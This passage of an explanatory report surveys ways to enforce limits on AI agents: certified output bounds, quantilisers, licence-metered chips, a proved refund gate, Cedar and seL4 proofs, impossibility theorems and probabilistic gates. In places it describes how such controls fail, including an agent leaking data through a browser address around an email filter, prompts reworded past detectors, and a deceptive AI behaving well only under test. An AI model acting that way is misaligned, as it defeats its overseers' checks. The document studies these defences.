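where *k* is a threshold that the designer chooses. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer. For any prompt at all, the probability that the system gives the answer *y* is then at most

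2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The proof is short. On each try, the main model proposes *y* with probability *L*(*y* | *x*), and the system accepts it only if that probability is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). The probability of returning *y* within *T* tries is therefore at most *T* times that limit.

Suppose the main model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token of a medical answer 0.05 and each token of a tax answer 0.01, so the ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's is 2 per token for the medical answer and 10 for the tax answer. With *k* = 2, the system accepts ratios of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the medical answer and rejects the tax answer. If the tax answer is ten tokens long and *T* = 1, the bound on the probability that the system outputs it is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker can get this answer past the filter only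 with a prompt that makes the main model almost certain not to propose it.

Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator choose a bound based on how often it can tolerate a forbidden answer. For a system that handles ten requests a second, allowing one forbidden answer a year requires a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That bound covers only one particular answer, and advice on tax fraud can be worded in countless ways. If a million forbidden answers each had a bound of 10⁻⁹, their combined bound would be one in a thousand, which allows about 315,000 forbidden answers a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all forbidden answers, and they certify the worst case in a sample of them instead.

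The team tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, and reports tight bounds with little increase in refusals. The guide for Shakespeare had only 33.7 million parameters, so the check need not take much compute. But the guide doesn't receive the question, so it can't check whether an answer fits it. VALID could let through a fluent medical answer that recommends the wrong dose. VALID is also closer to a filter on text than to a limit on the main model's ability, because the certificate applies only to the whole system. A thief who took only the main model would have a model that discusses tax fraud.

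### Quantilisers

VALID limits how much likelier an answer can be than it would be under a trusted model. An older proposal, for agents called quantilisers, applies the same idea to an agent's choice of actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilisers. It gives the example of an agent that tries to win as much money as possible on the stock market and may cause a crash if its goal doesn't mention crashes.

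A quantiliser starts from a trusted base distribution *P*, such as the actions that experienced staff would take and how often they would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the base probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to *P*. (If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in the same way.) No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *P*. If *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm that action *a* causes and *Q* is the quantiliser's distribution, then

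E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*P*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = E_P[*c*]/*q*.

Suppose the shop's staff make only one kind of harmful mistake, which costs €10,000 and happens once in 10,000 decisions, so they cause an average of €1 of harm per decision. With *q* = 0.01, a quantiliser makes that mistake at most once in 100 decisions, so its expected harm is at most €100 per decision. If the mistake scored highest on the agent's goal, an agent that always took the top-scoring action would make it every time, causing €10,000 of harm per decision.

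According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilising serves the stated goal best among all rules that cap each action's probability at the same multiple of its base probability.

The bound depends on knowing that the base distribution is safe, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. Records of past decisions are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one staff decision in a million costs €1 billion. This adds €1,000 to the average harm, but a record of 100,000 decisions would have about a 90% chance of containing no such decision. If it contained none, the shop would believe its bound was €100 when it was really about €100,000.

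The derivation requires that *c* is never negative, so that benefits cannot offset harms in the average. Otherwise, if one decision in 10,000 cost €1 million and another saved €1 million, the two would cancel out in the average, but the quantiliser might choose only the costly one.

The bound also applies only to a single choice. If an agent quantilises each step separately with *q* = 0.01, a disaster that takes three particular steps can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the base distribution. To avoid this, the agent would have to quantilise over whole plans, which requires a trusted distribution over plans.

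Even with a good base distribution, safety and usefulness conflict. If only one human action in a million would solve a problem, *q* has to be about one in a million, and the bound on harm rises to a million times the harm expected from the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* warns that accepting more risk may keep improving performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. It adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilisers. Quantilisation therefore suits work where ordinary practice already contains many good answers, such as replying to complaints, better than work that needs something no person would have tried.

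### Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Computing power is easier to measure than harm is. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that run only while they receive a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut down every system that depends on them by ceasing to issue new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro compare these chips to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

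If each licence covers *n* operations and the regulator issues *m* licences, the chips can perform at most *mn* operations. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and each licence lasts an hour. One licence then covers 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 28 million licences. A regulator that issued only a million would stop the run before it was 4% complete. If it stopped issuing licences altogether, the chips would run for at most another hour.

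A metered limit on chip operations limits computation exactly but ability only roughly, because better training methods can produce an equally able model with fewer operations. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so someone who stole a model might be able to run it on a few older chips that have no meter.

The chip also has to resist tampering by its owner. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving it sensors for changes in temperature, pressure and electric fields, and having it erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They note that Apple and Intel already build secure areas that can store keys into their processors. But they list among the unsolved problems proofs of tamper detection and a general method for proving that hardware obeys its rules. They also cite an attack in which a rare instruction gradually charges a capacitor hidden in the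 chip until it opens a back door.

Their 2023 paper thus proposes a scheme built partly from existing components. The scheme would need a global standard requiring every maker of sufficiently powerful chips to take part. It would also give attackers a new way to shut down systems that people rely on, by interrupting the supply of tokens or triggering the tamper sensors.

### The case for deliberately bounded AI

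All these methods would be easier to apply if developers built less general systems. *Bounded AI might be viable* starts from the view that the danger comes from systems whose effects have no known upper limit and which nobody can interrupt. The post argues that if researchers cannot make such systems safe in time, developers should build systems that are strong in a few areas and weak in the areas that would make them dangerous. Its central conjecture is that these limited systems could still deliver the main benefits of superintelligence.

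The post proposes a specification for each system that states how large its effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its intended domain. In one of its examples, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not understand human psychology well enough to manipulate people, or computers well enough to copy itself elsewhere. The post also cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It is very useful to biologists and is not going to cause a global catastrophe on its own.

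The main difficulty is that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. The post proposes a programming agent that writes good software but cannot deliberately introduce security holes, yet a programmer who can find and repair a security hole usually knows how to create one. The post notes that many valuable fields, including medical research, have this problem. It rules out automating AI safety research as a whole because people understand that field too poorly to set the bounds. In such fields, a developer may have to accept the dangerous ability and rely on limits on the model's authority instead.

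Some of the post's evidence is also dated. According to the post, written in early 2025, general knowledge did not automatically bring mastery of a particular field. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. But Ladner and colleagues report that a tool two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, a general coding agent, came second in the 2026 verification competition. The researchers' own knowledge of the field contributed, but the result still suggests that general models may not stay weak in specialised fields without deliberate effort to limit them.

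Developers can try to limit a model's abilities, for example by leaving whole subjects out of the training data, but it is hard to show that this has worked. If a model fails a test of persuasion, it may lack the ability, or the test may have been a bad one. Adding tools and other software to a model can also expand what it can do, as the post acknowledges, so developers would have to assess the whole system again after each change. They have little commercial reason to do all this while customers can buy a general model that does more. The post says that the largest AI companies are not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded.

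The shop has an easier choice, because its task is narrow. A small model could pick out the order number and the reason for each complaint, and ordinary code could do the rest. The small model would handle unusual complaints less well, but a thief could not use it to write convincing fraudulent emails.

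## Proving that the enforcement does what its rules say

The shop can tolerate an unreliable model only if the refund gate works. Tests can show that the gate handled the requests somebody tried, but a proof can cover every possible request, in any order, as long as its assumptions hold.

### An induction for the refund gate

With *S* as the amount paid today and *R* as the amount reserved, the shop wants to prove that

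*S* + *R* ≤ 2,000

at all times. A statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true is called an invariant. To prove one by induction, the shop checks the starting state and then each kind of event once, however many events a day contains.

At the start, *S* and *R* are both zero. Now suppose the invariant holds before an event that concerns a refund of *a*.

| Event | What the gate does | Effect on *S* + *R* |
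|---|---|---|
| It permits a request | Adds *a* to *R* | Rises by *a*, but the gate has just checked that *S* + *R* + *a* ≤ 2,000 |
| It refuses a request | Nothing | None |
| A payment succeeds | Moves *a* from *R* to *S* | None |
| A payment definitely fails | Subtracts *a* from *R* | Falls by *a* |
| The outcome is unknown | Keeps the reservation | None |
| Midnight passes | Sets *S* to zero and keeps *R* | Falls by *S* |

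No event can push the sum above 2,000, so no sequence of events can either.

The proof assumes that the check and the reservation are one indivisible step, that only the gate changes *S* and *R*, that both values survive a restart, and that the arithmetic is exact.

The proof also needs *a* > 0, because a "refund" of −€500 makes room for more real refunds. If other refunds fill that room and the negative payment then fails, the gate subtracts −500 from *R* and the sum rises from 2,000 to 2,500. Someone trying to prove the invariant without this condition would get stuck at that row of the table and discover the bug.

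The invariant covers only the gate's records, so it can hold even when the shop pays out more than the limit. Suppose the gate also set *R* to zero at midnight. Ten refunds of €200, reserved at 23:59, would vanish from the records, and the gate would permit ten more. If all twenty went through after midnight, *S* would be 4,000 and *R* would be −2,000. Their sum would still be 2,000, although the shop had paid out €4,000 in one day.

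The shop therefore needs a second statement, about the money *P* that has actually gone out today. If the gate keeps its reservations overnight, every payment is in *R* before it leaves and in either *R* or *S* for the rest of the day. No reservation is negative, so

*P* ≤ *S* + *R* ≤ 2,000.

This step also assumes that money can leave only through the gate. It assumes that the payment provider pays each request at most once and for the exact amount, reports successes and failures correctly, and uses the same midnight as the gate.

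### Policy, evaluator and the system beneath

People who call a gate "proved" may mean different things. A proof about the policy might show that these particular rules never permit a refund above €200. A proof about the evaluator, the program that applies rules to requests, shows that it gives the right answer for any set of rules. A proof about the underlying system shows that the operating system keeps other programs from interfering with the gate, which matters because even a correct evaluator doesn't help if the agent can overwrite *S*.

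The refund gate's trusted base consists of the policy, the evaluator, the code that updates *S* and *R*, the order database, the payment provider, the operating system, the compiler and the processor. It does not include the language model. A proof about one of these parts lets the shop rely on a precise statement instead of all of that part's code, but the shop must then also trust whatever checked the proof.

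In a machine-checked proof, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument in a formal language such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, and a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Readers don't have to trust the author or follow the argument, but they must read the definitions and the theorem to see what has been proved. For example, *LEANGUARD*'s theorem about its decisions applies to the agent's real effects only if the gate's observations are accurate and every consequential call passes through the gate.

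### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Amazon's rule language Cedar has two versions, a short model written in Lean and a much longer Rust program that customers use. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe proving seven properties of the model, including that a matching "forbid" rule always takes precedence, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that every evaluation finishes.

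No proof connects Cedar's Rust program to the model. The team judged the tools for verifying Rust directly too limited, so it runs the program and the model on millions of random policies and requests and compares the answers. Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes before use, and one of them could have kept the validator running forever. Random testing exposed 21 more bugs, 10 of them disagreements between the Rust program and the model. *LEANGUARD* avoids the gap between program and model by running the same Lean definitions that its theorems describe.

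Even the proved properties need careful reading, because Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation ends in an error. Suppose the shop writes its daily limit as a "forbid" rule. If evaluating that rule causes an error, a broad "permit" rule can let the refund through. The theorem about "forbid" rules still holds, because a rule that ends in an error has not matched.

The validator rules out only type errors, such as comparing a number with a name. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) also lists arithmetic overflow as a possible error, so an extremely large amount could disable a rule that adds it to the day's total. The shop can avoid this by writing the limit as a condition of the "permit" rule, so that an error leaves the request without permission.

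Torlak focuses mainly on proving facts about a particular policy. Her framework, SymCert, uses a solver to compare policies, much like the ceiling check described earlier. She proved that its answers are correct for well-formed data if the solver works correctly. A demonstration tool found likely mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of eight example applications.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, using the data it receives. It can check whether *S* + *R* + *a* exceeds 2,000, but the gate has to supply the right *S* and *R*, so the shop would still need the induction above.

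Amazon took another approach with the older engine that controls access to its cloud services and answers a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they rewrote the engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that the fast implementation matches a simpler specification, then translated the implementation into Java with their own compiler.

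The project took four years, and the specification, code and proofs took only a third of the effort. Much of the rest went into testing whether the specification was right. The team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and found rare cases where the specification had missed details of the old engine's behaviour. A proof could not have found these mismatches, because the code matched the specification. The team went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on all 10¹⁵ sampled decisions.

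### seL4: the system underneath

The evaluator runs on top of the operating system's kernel, which has full control over the hardware. The shop could run the agent and the gate as separate components on seL4, the kernel Alhindi used to confine agents. The integrity proof would then show that the agent cannot change *S* or *R* without permission. The confidentiality proof, which the seL4 project reports is now complete for 64-bit Arm processors, would show that the agent cannot read the payment password. Neither proof shows that the gate's arithmetic is correct.

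These proofs rest on fewer assumptions than they once did. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the verified C code, so the compiler no longer needs to be trusted there. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the parts of the kernel that could still contain faults are the handwritten assembly, the start-up code and the management of caches and address tables, which people review by hand. The project's summary of its assumptions also includes the hardware and direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor.

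Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the size and cost of the original project, which the table compares with the Amazon projects.

| Project | Lines of code or model | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar model | 1,673 | 5,714 | Not reported |
| SymCert | 2,239, including 566 trusted without proof | 21,747 | 663 hours |
| Amazon's cloud engine | 2,751 | 11,570, including the specification | Four years for a large team |
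| seL4 | 7,500 verified | 200,000 | 25 person-years, including design and new tools |

The ratios vary partly because the projects proved different things. It also helps to write the program in a language designed for proof, as Amazon did, rather than in C.

Later work can take much less effort. Once SymCert existed, Torlak needed one working day to build and prove five analyses for an Amazon service. At seL4's 2025 summit, Gerwin Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. One new platform needed no work from proof engineers.

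### What the impossibility theorems establish

Several theorems limit what can be verified about programs. One of them, Rice's theorem (1953), concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One example is "never requests more than €200". The theorem doesn't apply to "has fewer than 100 lines", which can be checked by counting the lines.

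Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a procedure that can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Then they construct a program that does two things:

1. It runs some other program *T* on an input *I*, in isolation from the world.
2. If *T* finishes, it does something harmful.

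This program causes harm if and only if *T* finishes. The imagined procedure could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the imagined procedure cannot exist.

To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They also define containment strictly, requiring the control to stop the system whenever it would cause harm and let it run otherwise.

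Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how access rights spread. They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check for certain rights, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

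They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and starting table. In their proof, the table's cells serve as the memory of a simulated general-purpose computer, and the right spreads only if the computation reaches its final state. No algorithm can answer the question for every starting table even when the system is limited to one particular set of commands.

The question is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation or if no command can create anything, but answering it can still take impractically long. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the original paper. The main theorem still holds, and they proved that several more natural versions of the question are also undecidable.

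### Why enforced limits are still possible

All these theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right answer in every case. An engineer needs an answer for only one design and can choose a design that makes the answer easy to find. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their own result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification".

They compared the problem to one in programming languages. No algorithm can tell, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous, but language designers can use grammars that pass a stricter test, which guarantees that they are unambiguous. In the same way, a shop whose agents create sub-agents could require that no sub-agent ever receives a right its parent lacks. It then follows by a short induction that no sub-agent can hold a right that none of the original agents had.

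*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential-risk research centre CSER, makes a similar point about particular programs. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is predictable, whatever Rice's theorem implies about programs in general. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is less reassuring now that coding agents write and run new programs all the time.

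Checking actions at run time works even for those agents. Suppose an agent's program runs a calculation that may never finish and then requests a refund of €5,000. It may be impossible to predict whether the request will ever come, but the gate doesn't need a prediction because it can refuse the request if it arrives. A gate would also stop the harmful program in the containment proof if the harmful action had to pass through it and the gate could detect the harm. Detecting harm is easy for an excessive payment but much harder for a manipulative message.

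A verifier can also reject any program it cannot prove safe, as Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware would. It never has to accept a dangerous program, but it will reject some harmless ones. This violates the containment paper's definition, which requires the control to allow every harmless program, but a shop can tolerate a few unnecessary refusals.

Another option is to restrict the rule language. Cedar's evaluations always finish, and its designers kept the language simple enough for a solver to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restrictions of this kind would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true if the restrictions apply to the system's reasoning, but restricting only the policy and the format of the system's requests leaves its reasoning unrestricted.

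McCann (2026) takes this route in *The Two Boundaries*, starting from Rice's theorem. One boundary surrounds everything a system can do, and the other surrounds everything its rules cover. In McCann's example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing email, so the agent leaks stolen data by putting it into a web address and opening that address in its browser. McCann argues that the only way to close such gaps for certain is to separate computing from acting. Programs may compute anything, but they can affect the world only by submitting structured requests, and one mechanism checks every request.

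The proposal is sound, but Rice's theorem supports it less than McCann suggests. He argues that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a rule. That is true of predicting the action, but a gate checks an action only after the program has requested it. He also applies the theorem to text filters, but it covers programs, not single messages. The real obstacle for filters, which he also describes, is that nobody can define "harmful" exactly.

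McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems in a companion paper, including one that every action a program can express passes through the check. He acknowledges that such a system will faithfully enforce a bad policy. He thinks most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding because they let code act on the world directly. Operating-system isolation can avoid some of that rebuilding by ensuring that an unmodified agent can act only through the check.

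Other impossibility claims set a much higher standard than the shop does. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and requires complete safety. He agrees that developers can verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses. His argument gives reason to doubt that a gate could contain every danger from a self-improving superintelligence, but it does not show that a payment cap is unenforceable.

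Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some malicious prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The theorem shows that every checker misses some true statement, but in the proof that statement is about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, which a guardrail doesn't have to judge. The claim also doesn't hold for every guardrail, because one that blocked all prompts would stop every attack, though it would be useless. Prompt filters do fail in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

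### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Proof used to take too much work for most software, but AI is changing that. By 2026, a system that combined a language model with conventional proof tools could prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, whose original proofs took specialists years. The figure overstates how much work AI saves, because people had already stated the theorems and divided the work into manageable steps. The remaining theorems may also include the hardest ones.

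Researchers are also using AI agents to verify parts of systems that earlier proofs left out. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) describes using them to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The paper's framework models the processor in enough detail to cover address tables, interrupts, direct memory access and power failures. seL4's proofs treat some of these as assumptions.

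An AI-written proof is as trustworthy as any other once a checker has accepted it, but the AI could have proved the wrong theorem. It might define "refund" so narrowly that the limit covers almost nothing, or add the desired conclusion as an assumption. *LEANGUARD* uses a script to reject any theorem that rests on a non-standard assumption or on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. People still have to read the definitions to catch any that are too narrow. A language model drafted *LEANGUARD*'s policies, and people then reviewed and corrected the rules by hand.

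The induction proof for the refund gate is far simpler than anything in the seL4 proof. A shop could reasonably ask a coding agent to write a machine-checked version and spend its own time on the few lines that define a refund, a day and a payment.

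## What a proof leaves out

The proof for the refund gate shows that at most €2,000 leaves the shop in a day if several things outside the gate work as expected. All enforcement guarantees are conditional in this way. If the payment provider pays a request twice, the proof is still correct, but the shop has lost the money.

### Four assumptions

Nearly every guarantee assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the gate's inputs are true, that the rule matches what people meant, and that the world model is accurate.

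The first of these can fail by accident. An employee might give another program the payment provider's password to clear a backlog, and then forget about it. The gate still limits the requests it receives, but the other program can make payments without any limit. The shop could find out by comparing the provider's statement with the gate's log every night, since a payment that appears only in the statement must have gone around the gate. This check comes too late to stop the payment, but it can reveal a problem that no proof about the gate's code could.

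False data can defeat a gate that works correctly. Suppose the shop's website lets customers replace the card on an old order. A thief who gets into a customer's account changes the card and then complains about the goods. The gate looks up the card in the shop's database, finds that it matches the requested destination, and pays the thief. The agent cannot write to that database, as the design requires, but the thief can change it through the website.

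Even a tiny program can provably follow its rule and still not do what its programmer intended. Leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), written by the organiser of a collection of leftpad programs with proofs, discusses another writer's argument that most of them, perhaps all, have bugs. The word "length" can cause trouble, for example, because a computer may store a single visible character as several codes. A program that counts codes correctly can still misalign the text on the screen.

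The world model matters most for machines that move. The earlier braking proof assumed that the brakes deliver a deceleration of 6 m/s², so a car travelling at 24 m/s can stop within 60 m. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the same car covers 12 m during the reaction time and 96 m while braking, for a total of 108 m. If the obstacle is 60 m away, the car hits it at about 17 m/s (61 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it applies only when the brakes deliver 6 m/s².

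The designers could redo the proof with weaker brakes:

| Braking the proof assumes | Stopping distance from 24 m/s | Highest safe speed with 60 m of clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry road) | 60 m | 24 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 108 m | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 300 m | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |

If the proof assumes ice, it is valid on all three roads, but it limits the car to 38 km/h even in bright sunshine. The car could instead measure the road's grip and adjust its limit, but the proof would then also depend on the grip sensor being accurate.

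### Where the bugs in verified software were

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent) whose developers had proved them correct. Many of the bugs were serious, including some that crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, sent the study's abstract to a mailing list for safety engineers.

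Faria (2017) replied under the same title that this might mislead people, and quoted more of the paper. The bugs were in what the proofs didn't cover: the specifications, the tools around the verifier, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the rest of the system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

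A specification can also omit a guarantee that the system needs. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a guarantee that a request takes effect at most once. Without it, the refund gate could meet its specification and still pay a customer twice.

A more recent example is lean-zip, a data-compression program with a correctness proof that AI agents produced, according to Bowne and Spindler (2026) in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*. Kiran Gopinathan ran it 105 million times on generated inputs and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) takes its title from the other, a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program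 needs.

Specifications and proofs can themselves be faulty. In February 2026, Cryspen wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, its cryptographic library. Symbolic Software (2026) responded by reporting three bugs. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and one was in a proof documented as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with Cryspen, so it was not a neutral source, but Amazon's team had also found gaps in the specification of its cloud engine.

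Even the proof checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bug that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of this true theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since written a fix.

These cases are too few, and too far from a random sample, to give a bug rate. They do suggest that the shop's testers would probably learn more from testing the restart routine and the code that connects to the payment provider than from sending the proved evaluator another million requests.

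### When the gate relies on a fallible detector

Some rules depend on facts that no program can establish for certain, such as whether an email contains personal data. A gate can use a detector for this, and a cautious designer might use two. Suppose one detector misses 1% of such emails and the other misses 2%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same email in

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

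or 0.02% of cases. But the emails that fool the first detector may also fool the second, for instance because both learned from similar examples. In the worst case, every email that the first one misses is among those the second one misses, so both fail in 1% of cases. That is fifty times the first figure. Without evidence about how the mistakes overlap, the designer can rely only on the 1%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents based on this reasoning. An engineer first measures how often each tool fails on cases with known answers and takes a cautious upper bound. As the agent works, the gate uses Datalog rules like those described earlier to keep a graph of how uncertain facts combine. Before each action, it computes the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the measured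 rates, however the failures are correlated. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the gate blocks the action.

In their example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove secrets from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

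| Step | If the facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The first file still contains secrets after redaction | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 |
| The merged file contains secrets | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would therefore release this file if it assumed independence. The error can be much larger. Running the same redaction tool twice on the same file leaves the failure rate at *p*, not the *p*² that independence would imply, because a tool that overlooks a name the first time will overlook it again.

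Judging each fact separately also loses information. If one message is confidential with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.25, a gate that ignores probabilities below 0.5 will ignore both. But an action that uses both messages could have a probability of up to 0.7 of using confidential information.

An exact calculation must consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of *n* facts, which is over a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. They prove that its answer may be too high but never too low. On one set of command-line tasks with a 20% threshold, the approximation blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, as the proof guarantees, and no others. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those actions. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on the two agent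 benchmarks.

Treating files as independent can overstate risk as well as understate it. When sensitive files tend to occur together, it exaggerates the chance that at least one file in a group is sensitive. In a version of the test with strongly correlated files, only 61% of the simulation's blocks were justified, compared with 98% of the new method's.

The test checked the calculation more than it checked security. The failure rates were random numbers, and the researchers left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules because they could not compute the exact answer. On long tasks the bound can reach 100% even when each risk is small, and the gate would then block everything. The method also needs a description of what each command does to sensitive data, which nobody can write in advance for a script the agent writes during the task.

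The proof's most demanding assumption is that attackers cannot influence when a tool fails. This is reasonable for a detector that reads only the company's own files, but much less so for one that reads customers' messages, because an attacker can reword a message until the detector misses it. A miss rate measured on ordinary messages is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector will miss an attacker's messages.

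### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using conditional guarantees for much more capable systems, including ones that might be too dangerous to let act freely. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. It has to handle known probabilities as well as uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability.
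- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example a maximum chance of a blackout. Ideally the public would deliberate about such limits.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

A capable but untrusted AI might propose a schedule for the power stations on a grid. The grid would follow the schedule only if a proof showed that, according to the world model, the risk of a blackout stayed within the limit. Nobody would need to understand the AI's own network, because the proof is about the schedule. The refund gate is a much smaller design of the same kind, and its world model is a few facts about payments.

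A guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing bad ever happens. It can be a proved upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that is certain to approach the right answer with more computing time. The estimate is the weakest of the three, because at any given moment the computer may not yet have found a rare disaster.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, since bridge engineers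 also rely on measured materials and generous safety margins.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Most of the objections concern the world model. Ammann (2025) collects and replies to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic, Andrew Dickson, points to the Perseverance lander on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof covered the physical landing or even a short circuit in the computer.

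Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but says the model need not be exact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The braking proof for ice works in the same way, and its 38 km/h figure shows how restrictive this approach can be. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but no useful plan would pass a check against it. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about how many important domains have a model that is broad enough to be sound and precise enough to permit useful work.

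Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, thinks there are very few. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls the claim that such approximations are feasible "risible" and the whole agenda "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require knowing exactly how much one doesn't know. Ammann's answer is a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a more conservative backup system when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor, but says it would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee.

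A guarantee that depends on the road's grip becomes more useful when the car can detect that its wheels are slipping. But the monitor has to detect the slip in time, and the backup has to work in conditions the designers did not foresee. If a car travelling at 24 m/s detects ice only when it is 60 m from an obstacle, it has no safe manoeuvre left.

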